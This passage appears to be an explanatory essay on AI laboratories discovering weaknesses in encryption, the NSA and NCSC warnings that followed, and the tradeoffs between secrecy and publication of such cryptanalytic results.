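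Anthropic also looked for better attacks that run on ordinary computers and found none against any mainstream lattice system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes some comfort from this. He reasons that the AI companies are evidently attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that this is the best they have found.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Several CIRG members were among the early readers, so the panel could publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) adds that Lean had checked the proofs. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on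 Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

CIRG is more worried about improvements to the attack, which it expects researchers to make soon. Nobody knows whether they will work at the sizes people use. CIRG still recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also encourages combining systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and wants NIST to approve more alternatives. NIST has already chosen one backup, HQC, which doesn't use lattices.

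Anthropic published the papers so that outsiders could check them, after concluding that its method could not become a practical threat. That conclusion may not hold for later versions, and publication gives everyone a head start on developing them. But governments and companies are now building ML-KEM into equipment that will last for decades. If structured lattices have a serious weakness, finding it in 2026 will be much cheaper than finding it after everyone has switched. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

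Anthropic had done something similar in the summer. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that a researcher developed with Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system. Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it in July. A post on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that HAWK was not a standard. Its designers needed to know about the attack, but no large group of users needed protection while they replaced HAWK.

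### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of America's military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

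The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the warning was not about the lattice papers, as many readers had assumed. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he described the discovery as new and valid, but wouldn't name the affected algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He expected any exploitation to come from states rather than criminals, and said that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

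In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

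The official statements therefore leave several important facts unknown:

- which systems are weak, and by how much
- how much computing an attack would need
- whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness
- whether any cryptographer outside the companies and governments has checked the work

People outside the two companies also know something about the discovery. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and couldn't give all the details. Nobody has said how much of the method these outsiders saw.

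Some defenders are using the time the delay has given them. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the replacement of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in backing a faster switch. Many people won't have to do anything. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and automatic updates will extend it. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

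The decision about when to publish is less reassuring, because the companies consult the US government on what to disclose, and the NSA both protects American messages and reads foreign ones. A weakness is useful to its codebreakers for as long as other countries keep using the affected system. In the 1970s, the agency asked IBM to keep differential cryptanalysis secret, partly because the technique worked against many other ciphers. This time the NSA has warned everyone to switch, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to exploit the weakness, but it could still want the companies to publish later than defenders would.

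Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, goes further and suspects that the NSA already knew. Wang's main clue is that in 2015 the agency approved a larger elliptic curve for top-secret material but not the common 256-bit ones. This is weak evidence, because an agency that wanted a wide margin of safety would have made the same choice. Whitehouse also called the discovery new, although he was relying on what the Americans had told his agency.

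### What the warning gave away

Valsorda published his analysis on the day of the warning. The NSA wanted people to find and replace some systems but still allowed others as stopgaps. He compared the two groups and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack didn't need a quantum computer, because the NSA had not mentioned any big advance in building one.

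Hurst read the same list that day and was less sure. The NSA's 2025 guidance already specified the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see them with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin note that the agency doesn't currently approve any of the listed systems for national security use and didn't describe them as broken. Valsorda may be right, but the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

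Attackers learned from the warning at least that a weakness exists and that an AI model can find one. That knowledge is an idea hazard because it may persuade someone with a good model to spend money on the search. They probably learned little about where to look, since a handful of systems protect most of the internet and any serious attacker would start with those. Secrecy was also already failing. According to Otto, the Guardian had reported on 28 November that AI laboratories were withholding findings that could upend the security of the internet. Officials could therefore only choose between issuing a vague warning and leaving the public with a rumour.

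Defenders got conflicting advice. Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, while the NSA still suggested large RSA keys as a stopgap. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should switch quickly. The timing made matters worse, because the NSA was urging people to adopt lattice-based standards two days after Anthropic announced a new attack on lattices.

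Some people seem to have acted on the warning at once. Tsai quotes a report that, within hours, 50 bitcoins moved to more secure addresses from each of four wallets untouched since the currency's first year. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, connected the warning with Bitcoin's fall to a two-year low, though the fall may have had other causes. If Valsorda guessed correctly, officials could have named the affected curves at little extra risk and spared engineers the guesswork. If not, the vague warning has hidden the real weakness from attackers, but some defenders may be replacing the wrong systems first.

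### October's results and the speed of rediscovery

In October, AI companies and researchers published results that overturned some of computer science's standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The best known of these assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Suppose a host has *n* possible guests and a list of demands, each with three ways to satisfy it, such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carol". The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every demand. Trying every list takes 2^*n* attempts, or about a million for 20 guests. Faster methods had reduced this to roughly 1.3^*n*, and the hypothesis held that the time needed must always grow exponentially with *n*.

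On 26 October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis by publishing an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic then posted its own version, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm without human input on 16 October, so Anthropic would have had it even if OpenAI had kept its proof secret.

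*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had disproved two more assumptions three weeks earlier. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes a number of steps that grows essentially as the square of the list's length. The paper reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps if the new method had no overheads, so nobody had a practical reason to delay publishing it. The paper also reduces the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network, from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

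The 3-SAT result did affect encryption slightly. CIRG mentions in a footnote that researchers have used OpenAI's refutation to design attacks on structured lattices. The attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The panel still recommends the lattice standards, so it evidently doesn't consider the attacks practical. But researchers turned a theorem about logic into a new attack on encryption within five weeks, and a reviewer checking OpenAI's results for danger in October could easily have missed the connection.

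The refutations are good evidence that rival laboratories now make the same discoveries at almost the same time, whereas outsiders took years to catch up with GCHQ. Rivals may usually be slower than this, because these problems were famous and both companies have unusually strong models. An attacker would also need a model good enough to find the particular weakness.

Such models may soon be easy to get. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, drawn mostly from past NIST competitions. Each model broke at least 65% of the ciphers and similar systems with known practical attacks, and at least six full-strength systems with no known practical attack. One of the five was GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop attacks on widely used encryption, but those safeguards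 don't apply to other companies' models that people run on their own computers.

This makes it risky to rely on long secrecy. If others have a 20% chance each year of finding a weakness, it has about an 88% chance of staying secret from early December until the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own systems. If they have a 20% chance each month, that falls to about 21%, and there is almost no chance that the weakness stays secret until Britain's 2030 deadline. Nobody knows the real rate, and an intelligence agency or criminal group that found the weakness would keep quiet about it.

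### Proving an attack without revealing it

The public has had to trust the companies and governments about the secret discoveries. Google avoided this problem in March by giving a zero-knowledge proof of its quantum attack. A small example shows how such a proof can convince a doubter. Using the prime 11 and the base 2 again, Alice has announced the number 8. She wants to convince Bob that she knows the secret exponent that produces it, 3, without telling him what the exponent is.

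1. Alice picks a random number from 0 to 9, say 6. She raises 2 to that power, divides by 11 and gives Bob the remainder, 9.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, he asks for her random number. She tells him 6, and he checks that it gives 9.
4. If it lands tails, he asks for the sum of her random number and her secret, less 10 if it reaches 10 or more. She tells him 9. Bob raises 2 to the ninth power and gets a remainder of 6. He then multiplies the two numbers she gave him earlier, 9 and 8, and 72 also leaves a remainder of 6.

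If Alice didn't know the exponent, she could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so she would fail about half the rounds. Her chance of passing 20 rounds would be less than one in a million. Bob never learns the exponent from her answers, because he sees either a random number or a sum in which the random number hides the exponent. With numbers this small he could try all ten exponents, so real versions use enormous numbers.

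Anthropic and OpenAI mention no such proof in their joint statement. One would suit them less well than it suited Google, because anyone who uses such a proof has to say publicly what they are proving. Google wanted people to know how small a quantum computer could break elliptic curves, but Anthropic and OpenAI are hiding which systems are weak.

For some attacks, the holder can publish an answer that anyone can check. When someone factors a large number, others can check the result by multiplying the factors, as Cole's audience did in 1903. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports two record factorizations from September. The previous public record for an RSA challenge number, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic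 factored an 896-bit number, which has 270 digits, on 19 September with Claude.

The agents needed no new theorem for either record. They adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Weis concluded that many organisations with large collections of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Withholding mathematics couldn't have prevented this, because the method was already public and the agents supplied the engineering. Most current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to break, but the records were a useful warning to anyone still running old equipment.

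### Cryptographers on delay

In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding unusually short steps in a lattice. The algorithm would not quite have broken the main lattice-based cryptographic systems, but a modest improvement to it might have. It had nine stages and used unfamiliar tools, and experts couldn't tell at first whether it worked. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last stage, and Chen withdrew the claim.

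Publishing Chen's paper openly caused alarm for a week, until other readers found a mistake in it. If Chen had shown the paper only to a government, officials might have steered people away from lattices because of that mistake. Proof checkers weaken this argument for openness, since one would have immediately rejected a complete formal proof of Chen's claim. But a proof checker can't determine whether an attack matters in practice. A panel of cryptographers had to explain why a correct and surprising theorem in Anthropic's lattice papers posed no threat to ML-KEM.

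Cryptographers also distrust secrecy because they come to trust a system by seeing it survive attacks. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, argued in December that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement, although the Trump administration had asked them to pause this research. Her argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a company should publish each one immediately. The two companies evidently agree, since they defend the research but withhold its results.

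The case for delay is that people replace encryption slowly. The secret may not last until every hospital and power company has switched, but each month without an attack lets more of them finish. Delay does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded, though some of them will matter less by the time anyone can read them.

CIRG proposes that AI companies share more than their successful attacks, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help engineers choose a replacement without giving anyone a working method, though a conspicuous gap in the list of systems that resisted could point to a secret weakness. The NCSC and CIRG also recommend designing systems so that people can replace one form of encryption quickly, which would mean the next dangerous result would have to stay secret for less time. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*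 treats this design work as part of the current switch.

The current secrecy has no public end date. Project Zero tells software makers when it will publish a flaw, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when, or whether, they will release their methods. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), a technology analyst's essay, warns against letting emergency secrecy become "a permanent monopoly over discovery". Setting a date for full publication would be risky while nobody knows how long the switch will take. The companies could instead commit to a date for independent cryptographers to review whether the secrecy is still necessary, which would not give attackers any useful information.
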